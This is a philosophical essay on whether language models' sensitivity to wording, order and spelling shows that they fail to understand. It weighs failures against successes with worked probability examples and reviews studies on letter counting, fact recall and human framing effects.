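1. Non-semantic features of a prompt never confuse anyone who understands the request.
2. Such features confuse language models.
3. Therefore, language models do not understand.

Anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. But the experiments support only a modest version of the second premise, that some of these features confuse some models on some prompts. That is little evidence about untested models, and developers replace models quickly. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) compares such testing to the punishment of the Danaides, who in Greek myth had to fill a basin full of holes. By the time someone shows that one system lacks an ability, people are claiming that a newer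 system has it.

### A premise without exceptions

The deduction depends on the word "never" in the first premise. If understanding only makes confusion unlikely, a confused answer doesn't prove a lack of understanding, just as one misspelling doesn't prove that the writer is a bad speller.

Hergert and colleagues come close to saying that the premise holds without exception. They write that the order in which a prompt lists the members of a set "should not have any effect on the answer" if the model correctly understands what a set is. This is plainly true as a standard for right answers, but as a prediction it means that a system that understands sets will never slip. The seven models in their study averaged 98.6%, which is good for a system that occasionally slips but well short of perfect.

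*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding in a way that allows no exceptions. For a concept such as the haiku, let X be the set of all strings relevant to it, including possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f: X → {0, 1} that marks each string as invalid or valid. Only one interpretation, f*, is correct, and understanding the concept means having f(x) = f*(x) for every x in X, so anyone who misjudges even one string doesn't understand it. Nobody can check every string, so examiners rely on what the paper calls a keystone, a small set of questions that people answer correctly only if their interpretation is f*. A model that answers the keystone questions correctly but has f ≠ f* has "potemkin understanding", named after villages that were only facades.

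The definition is hard to apply to people. Suppose a woman explains correctly that a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables, then miscounts and accepts a poem whose first line has six. If her interpretation is just the sum of her answers, then f ≠ f* even though she passed the keystone, so by the definition her understanding is a facade. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that human misunderstandings are few and orderly, so that someone who believes in a 5-8-5 pattern, for example, will get every example wrong in the same way. That's plausible, but it doesn't cover her miscount, which isn't a misunderstanding. To avoid concluding that her understanding is a facade, we have to distinguish what she takes a haiku to be from what she answers on one occasion, and we then have to allow the same distinction for a model.

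In the paper, seven models, including GPT-4o, correctly defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit an example, and they misclassified more than a quarter of the examples they were shown. Random guessing would misclassify half. GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme well, wrote lines that did not fit it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme. The error rates are too high to be isolated slips, and they are evidence of a gap between explaining a concept and using it. But explaining a rhyme scheme and writing in it are different tasks, so this gap is not evidence that a prompt's form confused the models.

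Keller and Eisenmann argue that inferring the lack of an ability from a failure would be valid if abilities were all-or-nothing, but that they are not. This concedes too much to the critic, because the inference also requires that whoever has the ability always displays it. Knowing a password is all-or-nothing, yet people who know their password sometimes mistype it.

A critic can repair the premise by claiming only that non-semantic features never confuse anyone who *fully* understands. This may be true, but then the conclusion is only that models do not fully understand, which many defenders would accept. The critic could instead claim that such features never *systematically* confuse a reader who understands. That is also plausible, but the critic then has to show that models are systematically confused, which a collection of striking examples cannot do.

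### From one task to all tasks

Suppose the repaired argument works for some task, such as set membership. Failure on that task then shows at most that the model doesn't understand it. The claim that the model understands nothing covers every task, so the critic needs a further premise, that any system that understands at least one task also understands this one.

This premise is false of people for most tasks. A judge who understands contract law may be hopeless at algebra. The premise is more plausible for very elementary tasks. Hergert and colleagues suggest that the set is perhaps the most fundamental concept in human thinking, and someone might argue that a system with no grasp of sets could not understand anything that involves sorting things into kinds. But this argument requires that the system actually lack the concept, and 98.6% accuracy is poor evidence that it does. Hergert and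 colleagues do not draw such a general conclusion.

A critic might instead argue that the same network produces a model's answers on every task, so if a failure shows that it matches patterns, its successes must be pattern matching too. But a schoolboy uses the same brain to recite a Latin poem he has learned by rote and to follow the rules of football, which he understands. Brittleness is evidence about the answers that change with the form of the prompt, so the critic still needs evidence about how the model produces the answers that don't.

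### Failures as evidence

Critics have a better argument if they treat failures as evidence against understanding instead of trying to deduce its absence. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a student who does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests. The tutor concludes that the student has mastered arithmetic, then learns that the student does no better than chance on other instructors' tests. That would be hard to explain if the student understood arithmetic. Perhaps the student was cheating, or the tutor kept reusing questions and the student memorised the answers.

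This is the robustness strategy, which Grzankowski and colleagues set out in three steps:

1. If a model has an ability, it should perform robustly on any type of task for which the ability is sufficient.
2. The model fails at some task of that type.
3. So we should lower our confidence that the model has the ability, because the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

This argument, unlike the deduction, is an inference to the best explanation. We compare the hypotheses that could explain a record and favour the one that explains it best. Such an inference can make a lack of understanding more probable but cannot prove it.

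The third step combines the claim that a failure makes an ability less probable with the claim that the ability is not the best explanation of the whole record. The first can be true without the second if the rest of the record is good enough. Grzankowski and colleagues say that an isolated failure is rarely enough to rule out an ability, since an auxiliary factor may have caused it and people with the ability also make predictable errors. The example of the student is convincing because the student's failures are so widespread. GPT-6.2 Astra rarely failed a prompt in *Humanity's First Exam*, so it doesn't resemble that student.

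Researchers argued this way before chatbots were common, sometimes from surprising successes. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021), most models did about as well with irrelevant instructions as with helpful ones, an example of the missed change of meaning described earlier. The paper concluded that this "casts major doubts" on whether models understand instructions as people do, which again falls short of proof that they don't.

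Researchers disagree about whether failures or successes deserve more weight. According to Warstadt and Bowman, a success proves that at least one neural network can do the task, but a failure may reflect only the current state of the technology. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) replies that a success proves little unless the test can distinguish success from failure, whereas a failure shows that this particular model, with its training, is not an appropriate model of cognition. I doubt that either rule holds in general, because the weight of an answer depends on how likely a model that understands would be to give it, compared with a model that doesn't.

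### Fifteen successes and a failure

Suppose that someone who understands a kind of problem gets 3% of its versions wrong, that a pattern matcher gets 50% wrong (both figures are invented), and that we start with even odds between the two. If we learn only that a model got one version wrong, the odds that it understands fall to 0.03 / 0.50, or 0.06 to 1, which is a probability of about 6%. On that evidence alone, the case against understanding looks very strong.

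Now suppose that the model also solved 15 other versions. The probability of this record is

with understanding: 0.97¹⁵ × 0.03 ≈ 0.0190

with pattern matching: 0.50¹⁵ × 0.50 ≈ 0.000015

The first is about 1,245 times the second, so the probability of understanding is over 99.9%. The pattern matcher explains the failure much better, but it would almost never have got the other 15 right.

The result changes greatly if the pattern matcher is more capable. If it errs on only 20% of versions, the probability that it would produce this record is 0.80¹⁵ × 0.20 ≈ 0.0070, and the probability of understanding is about 73%. If it errs on 10%, the probability of understanding is 48%, slightly lower than before we saw any answers.

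| Pattern matcher's error rate | Failure alone, from even odds | Full record, from even odds | Full record, starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | over 99.9% | 93% |
| 20% | 13% | 73% | 3% |
| 10% | 23% | 48% | 1% |

The last column starts at 1%, for readers who think even odds are too generous. Ullman recommends a strong presumption against understanding, because people readily see minds where there are none, for instance in the wind. The record still overcomes this presumption when the rival is a poor pattern matcher, but not when the rival errs on 20% of versions or fewer.

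So two people can agree on every answer a model gave and still disagree about whether it understands, because they disagree about how much a system could do without understanding. For a sceptic who thinks pattern matching can do nearly everything, a model's successes are only weak evidence that it understands, but its failures are also weaker evidence that it doesn't, as the column for a single failure shows.

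The calculation assumes that the trials are independent: once we know which kind of system we are testing, success on one version doesn't make success on another more likely. In practice, versions of a problem are often near copies. If the pattern matcher has memorised the template behind all 15 solved versions, it will tend to solve all of them or none, so the 15 successes together count for about as much as one. The ratio is then (0.97 × 0.03) / (0.50 × 0.50), or about 0.12, and the probability of understanding is only about 10%.

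Ullman imagines a machine that correctly answers 100 questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 but fails completely on 213 × 261. Ullman says that we should not average these results and credit the machine with over 99% success at multiplication, because the failure suggests that it memorised the answers and never learned a general method. This seems right, because a machine that had only memorised a multiplication table would do as well on the 100 easy questions as one that can multiply.

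However, 213 × 261 is a different problem from 5 × 5, and a harder one. The example shows that one failure can outweigh many successes when the failed problem is outside the range a memoriser could cover. It doesn't show that failing a reworded version of 5 × 5 would count as much.

### How new a question must be

A success counts for more if the question could not have been in the model's training data. Developers rarely disclose that data, so researchers write new questions. Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of a test about false beliefs. If the original test was in the training data, a version that changes only the characters' names may count as contaminated too. A quite different story about people with differing beliefs is a better test. Grzankowski and colleagues leave open how much novelty is enough, but say that a critic who uses the robustness strategy should ideally have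 an answer. The question is awkward for critics because people also rely heavily on what they have seen before.

Most tests of brittleness use minor variations, such as a new name or a doubled space, because anything larger might change the request. Suppose a critic dismisses success on these variations because a pattern matcher would manage them easily, say with an error rate of 5%. If a system that understands has an error rate of 3%, each success multiplies the odds of understanding by only 0.97 / 0.95, or 1.02. But a failure multiplies them by 0.03 / 0.05, or 0.6, which lowers a probability of 50% to 38% instead of 6%. Failure is weaker evidence here because a pattern matcher would also rarely fail on variations so close to familiar material.

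A critic can avoid this by saying that a pattern matcher depends on exact wording, so tiny changes often defeat it. That makes failures informative again, but it also makes the model's successes on reworded prompts count in its favour. The critic can't consistently discount the successes on the grounds that rewording is easy for a pattern matcher and also stress the failures on the grounds that it is hard.

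Ullman's paper contains an accidental example of a minimal change. In the story with the transparent bag, Sam is delighted to have found the bag, and GPT-3.5 was asked to complete the sentence "She loves eating". An earlier version of the paper reported that it chose chocolate. Ullman later traced this to a doubled space before one of the sentences. With a single space the model preferred popcorn, by 58% to 36%, and with two spaces it preferred chocolate, at 53%. This is good evidence that GPT-3.5's computation depended on the exact form of the prompt, though its preference was weak in both cases. Newer models withstand many more such changes, and anyone who counts this failure against GPT-3.5 should count that robustness in the newer models' favour.

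### Which ability failed

Most tasks require several abilities, so a failure doesn't show which one was missing. In another of Ullman's stories, John leaves a cat on a basket. While he is away, Mark moves the cat onto a box, where John can see it when he comes back and looks around. GPT-3.5 gave a 97% probability that John thought the cat was still on the basket. Ullman concludes that the model has probably not acquired anything like a grasp of other minds, but allows that this failure may come from a poor understanding of scenes or spatial relations.

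Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to separate such causes by altering the transparent-bag story a little at a time, each time to test one explanation of the failure. Often, the model failed to infer that a person who sees a transparent container knows what is in it. We could classify this as a failure to reason about minds, since it concerns what a person comes to know by looking. Or we could say that the model can reason about beliefs but lacks a piece of knowledge about seeing. Both descriptions fit the same errors, but only the first supports Ullman's conclusion.

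Grzankowski and colleagues call the question of how finely to divide up abilities and mental states the specificity problem. In their example, people usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts what they believe. If that discomfort is part of what a belief is, a system that never feels it has no beliefs. But if a belief is whatever lets a system make simple assertions or choose between actions, a chess computer has beliefs. Hardly anyone would say that every departure from human behaviour disproves an ability, though almost everyone would accept a catastrophic pattern of errors as disproof. Language models fall in between, since they make errors that people would not make but do as well as people or better on other tasks.

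The same choice arises for sets. Most of the models that Hergert and colleagues tested have the concept of a set if having it allows for occasional slips, but none has it if a single slip rules it out. The more narrowly an ability is defined, the more a single failure reveals about it, but the less its absence matters for understanding in general. Proving that a model lacks the ability to judge membership in three-member sets of card suits, whatever order the suits are listed in, falls far short of showing that the model understands nothing.

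### Interpolation between examples

Sceptics can answer much of this by describing the alternative to understanding more carefully. The philosopher Ned Block imagined the crudest alternative, a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up replies in a database of all possible exchanges. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not literally like this, because they produce text that was not in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. They also consider whether the models are approximate lookup tables, and broadly conclude that they are not.

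The more sophisticated sceptic says that models interpolate. In statistics, interpolating means making predictions for cases similar enough to the training examples, while extrapolating means making them for cases with little or no support in the training data. On this hypothesis, a model succeeds on familiar material, including new questions that fall between old ones, and becomes unreliable outside that range. The sceptic can therefore explain fifteen successes on ordinary word problems as interpolation. Ullman similarly suggests that a model might learn a "smooth tiling" of the space of possible examples. If researchers publish every kind of question on which models fail, developers can train on those questions too, and later successes will not show whether the model learned to reason or only filled in the gaps.

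I think the sceptic's best reply is the hypothesis that models rely on superficial pattern matching. It explains why models can be both impressive and brittle, and it predicts the brittleness. Grzankowski and colleagues contrast it with the remark that models only predict the next token, which fits any behaviour and so predicts neither robustness nor brittleness.

It also allows tests, because researchers can train small models on restricted data and so know exactly what is new to them. The results that Millière and Buckner review are mixed. Models trained only on sentences in which the verb stands next to its subject still made the two agree when many words separated them. On artificial benchmarks, models were nearly perfect at using known words in familiar structures but failed almost completely at structures not seen in training, such as deeper nesting of phrases. Later work traced much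 of that failure to superficial quirks of the benchmarks, and models improved significantly once researchers removed those quirks. So at least some small networks extrapolate a grammatical rule, which the strictest form of the hypothesis rules out.

### Proofs of open conjectures

For large models, nobody can control the training data in this way, but researchers can instead use problems that no one had solved, since no correct solution can have been in the data. In 2026, AI systems solved some very famous ones. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer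 can check that every step follows from definitions, assumptions and earlier results. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, it runs to 17 million lines, and independent mathematicians verified all the steps with several proof-checkers the next day. In September, OpenAI had already released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

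If interpolation means answering by resemblance to solved examples of the same problem, it does not predict this proof. There were no solved examples, and after 167 years of failed attempts, a proof is unlikely to have been close to known ones. A system with some mathematical understanding would very probably have failed too, as all human mathematicians had, but the strength of the evidence depends on how much likelier it was to succeed than an interpolator. The numbers here are again invented, but if such a system had one chance in a thousand of contributing to such a proof, and a simple interpolator one in a million, the proof would raise a sceptic's credence that the system has some understanding from 1% to about 91%.

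A sceptic might reply that the steps were familiar even if the proof was new. Each line may resemble lines in other proofs, so the model could have produced the proof by interpolating many times. Lean also rejects invalid steps, so even an unreliable system can keep trying until it finds a valid one. This helps explain how a system that sometimes fails at simple questions can produce a correct proof. But Lean only checks that a step is valid, not that it helps complete the proof. With ten valid options at each of 100 steps, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, far too many to try blindly, so something has to select the promising ones.

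Perhaps the model selects steps in a proof by their resemblance to promising steps in other proofs. Human mathematicians also do this to a large extent, and nobody concludes that they don't understand mathematics. If "interpolation" covers any new combination of familiar methods, it is no longer clearly an alternative to understanding. Grzankowski and colleagues argue more generally that an explanation meant to debunk a mental ability must compete with that ability, not merely describe the same process at another level. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025), who hold that sophisticated language models fully understand, call one form of this error the "Just an X" fallacy.

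The proof's form gives the sceptic a better objection. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Understanding a subject involves grasping how its parts fit together, and a proof like this may be correct even if no person or machine has grasped why the theorem is true. Claude may still have that grasp even though people can't read the proof, but the proof does not establish that it does. Alpöge also worked with Claude, so the proof is not evidence about Claude alone.

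These objections limit what the proof shows about insight, but they give little support to the claim that language models understand nothing. That claim covers every task, so a single case of understanding refutes it. Failures on riddles or reordered lists, however many, can't establish it without a premise that connects those tasks to the rest. A critic can accept that a model contributed substantially to the proof and still say that it understood none of the mathematics. But since the proof is correct, the critic can't give brittleness as the reason and would need an argument that doesn't rely on errors, such as Searle's.

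## Whether a failure shows that the ability is missing

Critics who use the robustness strategy have a sound argument only if the model fails because it lacks the ability being tested. Defenders often reply that the model has the ability and something else caused the failure. People often explain one another's failures this way, and they are often right, but it is harder to tell when the explanation is correct for a machine.

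### From Chomsky to language models

The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence, what speakers know about their language, and performance, what they actually say, in 1965. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of native English speakers who accidentally say "I swimmed yesterday", or lose track of a sentence with several nested clauses. They know how to conjugate "swim" and how clauses fit together, but their memory and attention are limited. When the same people fail to follow a sentence in Mandarin, it is because they don't know the language.

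Developmental psychologists have relied heavily on the distinction between lacking an ability and failing to show it. Babies drop their favourite toys without seeming to care where they land, which might suggest that they know nothing about gravity. But when researchers showed babies puppet shows, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support than at objects resting on something, as if surprised. Watching a show doesn't require the fine motor control that holding a toy does, so this test revealed knowledge that their ordinary behaviour had not shown.

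The same method can confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers never learn to speak, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky in a human family and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone thinks this result makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language, and argues that we should test machines the same way before drawing conclusions from their failures.

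Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for ignoring the auxiliary factors that can make a model perform poorly despite its competence. In an earlier preprint, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success "under ideal conditions". This definition doesn't attribute human-like knowledge to a machine, but it also doesn't specify which conditions are ideal.

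### Three auxiliary factors

One kind of auxiliary factor is a task demand, something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Suppose we want to know whether a model is sensitive to subject-verb agreement. We could show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", ask which is better English, and tell it to reply with 1 or 2. Or we could just compare the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences. Hu and Frank, whose work Millière and Rathkopf describe, found that comparing probabilities often gave better results. Asking which sentence is better English also requires an explicit judgement about grammar, and a four-year-old who uses "has" and "have" correctly may still be baffled by the question.

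But probabilities are not always a better guide than written answers. In the multiple-choice tests described earlier, models looked more sensitive to the prompt when judged by the probabilities of the options than when judged by their written answers. A sceptic can also say that a higher probability for "every child has" only reflects how common such phrases are in the training data.

Models can also fail because a standard network does a limited amount of computation before it produces each token, which may be too little for the problem. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing as often as the researchers like. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars to make lamps, but who needed larger jars because the ___ "were too big". After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", and after more it favoured "glow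 sticks", the correct answer. Neither the prompt nor the network had changed, so the early error did not show that the model was unable to solve the problem.

The third factor is interference, in which another process disrupts the mechanism that would have solved the problem. Nanda and colleagues studied small networks that learned modular addition, which is arithmetic as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. A network could develop a general method and still do badly on new sums because the answers it had memorised from its training examples got in the way. Its performance improved when further training removed the memorised answers, so anyone who tested it before then would have underestimated its ability.

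### The letters in "strawberry"

Many language models used to answer that "strawberry" has two r's. The usual explanation is that their input does not contain the individual letters. A typical tokenizer splits the word into "st", "raw" and "berry", as *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) notes, and the network receives a number for each. To answer correctly, it would need to have learned elsewhere that these tokens contain zero, one and two r's. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, gives this explanation and says that the error persisted "until recently".

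If this is right, the error resembles a limit of perception. Someone who has learned English only by ear may be able to count and still not know how many r's are in "strawberry". *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* similarly points out that a person whose view is blocked has not lost the ability to read.

The experiments only partly support this explanation. In *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025), Conde, Martínez and colleagues asked GPT-4o to count the r's in 7,790 words, and it got 15.25% wrong. After they trained it further on the correct counts for another 7,790 words, its error rate on the original words fell to 0.74%. They suggest that the model had learned how many r's each token contains, which fits the idea that it had lacked this information.

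However, the same training also reduced the error rate in counting m's from 11.77% to 1.60%. The number of r's in a word barely helps predict the number of m's, so the model probably already had a good deal of information about spelling and learned to use it. Its error rate in counting a's barely changed, which shows that it did not learn a fully general method.

If the way a word is split into tokens were the main obstacle, one might also expect it to predict the errors. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested this on seven models. When the models counted a particular letter, the number of tokens in the word correlated only weakly with accuracy (−0.05 on average). The length of the word (−0.21) and the true count (−0.31) had stronger correlations. Tokens seemed to matter more when models had to say where in a word a letter first appears, since they did worse when the letter was inside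 a long token (−0.23). These correlations compare words that all reached the models as tokens, so they don't show how well the models would have done with separate letters.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found the correct letter count in the middle layers of several models. The last layers then suppressed it, even in larger models and models trained to follow instructions, so the errors came from interference rather than a limit of perception. In an example from *State Stream Transformer*, a model wrote out S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y and still counted two r's. Tokenization is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it.

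### Facts that models store but fail to recall

A larger study asks whether models get facts wrong because they never stored them or because they can't retrieve them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, a Google paper, took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They put ten questions about each fact to 13 models and had each model answer every question eight times. If g(q) is the share of correct answers to question q, leaving out any that could not be graded as right or wrong, then

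a model encodes a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of two questions;

a model knows a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for all of four other questions.

The two questions about encoding come with the Wikipedia text that leads up to the fact. The other four come without context. Two of those four ask for the item that comes later in the Wikipedia text, and two ask for the earlier one. In each pair, one question is close to Wikipedia's wording and the other is worded more naturally.

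GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of them when they had to answer immediately, and 11–12% when they could reason first. Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and directly recalled 63.3% of those it had encoded. For the most visited pages, it encoded 99.5% of the facts and directly recalled 84.6% of those.

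Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions, since one success is enough to count a fact as encoded, but one failure is enough to count it as not known. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each question about a fact, it would encode 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) but know only 66% of them (0.9⁴), even though every question was equally hard. Questions about the same fact tend to be passed or failed together, so the actual effect of the definitions is smaller, but it probably also widens the gap between rare and popular facts.

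The results for reversed questions are better evidence, because the same rule applies in both directions. Of the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse. Reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice versions. Calderon and Yona (2026) conclude in their summary of the study, *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, that the models have stored the connection and can recognise the answer but have trouble producing it.

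Reasoning before answering let models trained to reason recover 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with 5–20% of those they had not encoded. This is surprising because each question concerns a single fact and leaves little to work out. In *Thinking to recall*, Gekhman and Herzig (2026) attribute the effect partly to the extra computation that the added tokens allow, and partly to the model writing down related facts, which primes it to recall the right one. Models may therefore fail to recall simple facts partly because of a computational limit.

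The study is good evidence that a model can answer wrongly even when it has stored the relevant knowledge, but not that non-semantic features cause this. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests comparing the two styles of wording and found no significant difference in any of them. Reversing a question does affect recall, but the reversed question has a different answer, so it is a different request.

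### Whether any failure would count

A sceptic can object that defenders can use the distinction between competence and performance to excuse every failure. If competence is what a system could do under ideal conditions, they can always say that the conditions were not ideal. Similarly, if a man claims to speak Finnish but blames the conditions whenever he fails to, we learn nothing from his claim.

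People can use the distinction just as easily to dismiss successes. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, notes that people have used it to deny that language models are relevant to linguistic theory, because they assume the models capture only how people use language and not the competence behind it.

The inference to the best explanation that Grzankowski and colleagues describe needs a standard for judging explanations to settle the matter, because the man who claims to speak Finnish can always offer some explanation for his failure. An appeal to an auxiliary factor is testable if there is evidence of the factor besides the failure it is supposed to explain, and if removing the factor should restore performance.

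Sometimes the appeal fails this test, as it did for Nim Chimpsky. Firestone describes a similar case in which Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge relations between shapes. The networks easily learned to tell whether one shape enclosed another, but all of them stayed at or near chance at telling whether two shapes were the same. The researchers ruled out poor acuity as the cause. An awkward answer format didn't cause the failure either, since the networks had only two answers to choose from. Firestone concludes that this difference from people is deep.

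A dispute about analogies shows how the test could work for language models. Webb and colleagues reported that models could match or surpass people on puzzles in which one string of letters changes and the solver must change another string in the same way. Lewis and Mitchell then reordered the alphabet, and the models did worse, which they took as evidence that the models have no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version requires counting positions in the alphabet. There is separate evidence that models count badly, from tasks that involve no analogies. If Webb and colleagues are right, the same models should also solve the puzzles when they can run a program that counts for them. Excusing failures on the kiwi problem as misplaced cooperation led to a similar prediction, which was wrong for two small models.

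An aid that removes an obstacle must not also supply the ability being tested. For example, a counting program is a fair aid in a test of analogies but not in a test of counting. Further training is a doubtful aid because it may create the ability instead of revealing it. That could explain GPT-4o's improvement with r's, though its improvement with m's is harder to explain that way. The isolated failures in *Humanity's First Exam* suggest that the models had the ability, but they don't show what blocked it.

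### Right for the wrong reasons

Successes need the same scrutiny as failures. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* points out that a model may answer correctly because it saw the questions in training, or because it interpolates from similar ones by what the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval.

*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the leading models of November 2025 answered correctly when asked how many r's are in "strawberry", but that slight variations on the question could still mislead them. One model went wrong when "strawberry" had an extra r and the question included a confusing parenthesis. These examples are a few screenshots from attempts to trip the models up, so they don't show how often such errors occur. The paper also gives evidence that developers had trained recent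 models on the question itself. If a model has memorized the answer "three", giving that answer is no evidence that it can count letters.

Anyone who defends a model's ability by asking critics to remove obstacles from a test should also be willing to remove shortcuts. If a model can count letters, it should be able to count them in invented words, where it can't have learned the answer in training.

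### An ability that layout can block

Even if the defender shows that a model has an ability which a change of layout sometimes blocks, the sceptic can deny that this is what we meant by understanding. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) makes stability part of the definition of competence. It gives models paired versions of problems about what is in front of or behind what, in chains of up to 1,024 links, and checks whether they get both right, both wrong, or only one right.

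On chains of up to 128 links, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 each got at least 94.0% of the original versions right, and each model's two answers agreed in at least 87.9% of pairs. On the longest chains, GPT-4.1 averaged 73.1% across both versions, but it got both right in only 56.8% of pairs and just one right in about a third. The paper concludes that these models perform reasonably well over a limited range but fail its condition for competence over the full range.

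Whether the definition of understanding should include stability depends on what kind of understanding we mean. If we mean a grasp of arithmetic, the layout of the question isn't part of it. A mathematician who can't read a colleague's handwriting still knows mathematics, and a model that fails when someone changes the punctuation may similarly still be able to do arithmetic.

To comprehend a request is to recover its content from whatever form it takes, so coping with different layouts is part of the ability and not just a condition for displaying it. If a man could follow recipes only in the typeface of his mother's cookbook, we would say that he had learned the book but not how to read. So although the defender might treat tokens as an auxiliary factor in a test of counting, they can't treat layout that way in a test of comprehension.

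A woman who can read a thousand typefaces but not one other can still read. A model that very rarely changes its answer when the punctuation changes is more like her. If it does so often, it falls short in comprehension, even if nothing is wrong with its arithmetic.

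## Whether people are confused in the same way

A common reply to the argument from brittleness is that wording confuses people too. Survey researchers test their wording in advance because they have long known that two questions with the same meaning can get different answers. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compares this effect with the behavior of language models. It reports that restructuring the clauses of an instruction shifted a model's annotations by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to other phrasings, though replacing words with synonyms made no significant difference. Defenders of the models ask why sensitivity to wording should show that models understand nothing when it is not taken to show that about people.

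### The parity argument

Written out, the reply has two steps:

1. Non-semantic features of a request sometimes sway people who understand it.
2. So the fact that such features sway a language model does not show, by itself, that the model fails to understand.

One good human example is enough to refute the premise that non-semantic features never confuse anyone who understands. Some defenders also argue that we should treat a model's confusion just as we treat a person's. That is right only if the two kinds of confusion are alike in whatever makes us excuse people.

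In perhaps the best-known example, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people in 1981 to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The first would save 200 people. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of those who read this version, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of them chose the first. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the wording determined the choice for at least half of the people.

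The phrase "200 will be saved" might mean "at least 200", which would make the two versions slightly different in content. Still, hardly anyone concludes that these people don't understand death or probability. Grzankowski and colleagues make the same point about the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate two claims together as more probable than one of them alone. Psychologists take it to show that people rely on a rule of thumb in some contexts, not that they can't judge such probabilities.

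### The same changes for people and models

Tversky and Kahneman's example is enough for the modest version of the argument, but it doesn't show whether the changes that sway models also sway people. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave people and models the same prompts, which asked them either to rate how offensive a text is or to name the emotion in it. Each task had a base prompt and nine variants. Ten people answered each version for each text, and each person saw only one version per task. Five open models, released in 2023 and 2024, answered each version 100 times.

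Li and colleagues measured how far each variant shifted the distribution of answers, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the answers to the base prompt, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical. The average was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. This is weak evidence that people are more brittle, because a sample of ten answers varies a good deal by chance. Changing a conjunction in the emotion prompt gave a divergence of only 0.03 in the models but 0.32 in people, so a figure of about 0.3 for people probably reflects little more than the small sample. The researchers therefore also tested whether people's answers shifted by more than chance would explain.

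| Change to the prompt | Task | Models (average) | People | Significant in people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different number of grades on the scale | Offensiveness | 0.47 | 0.35 | Yes |
| Synonyms for the labels | Emotion | 0.42 | 0.44 | Yes |
| Labels in reverse order | Offensiveness | 0.27 | 0.32 | Yes |
| Labels in shuffled order | Emotion | 0.21 | 0.29 | No |
| Typing errors in the labels | Offensiveness | 0.23 | 0.29 | No |
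| Typing errors in the labels | Emotion | 0.25 | 0.34 | Yes |
| Labels in capitals | Offensiveness | 0.25 | 0.30 | No |
| A request to be careful | Emotion | 0.07 | 0.34 | Yes |

New labels had the largest effect on both people and models. This is weak evidence that the two are confused in the same way, because someone who has to use a different scale is arguably answering a different request. Capital letters come much closer to changing only the form of the prompt. On the offensiveness task, they affected the models, with effects ranging from 0.11 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.45 for Falcon3-7B, but had no detectable effect on people.

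The results for order and spelling are mixed. Li and colleagues conclude that both affect people less than models, but reversing the labels shifted people's ratings of offensiveness, and misspelled labels shifted their choice of emotion. A request to be careful changed people's answers about emotion but barely affected the models'. This last result was only just significant, and 18 tests would be expected to produce about one false positive.

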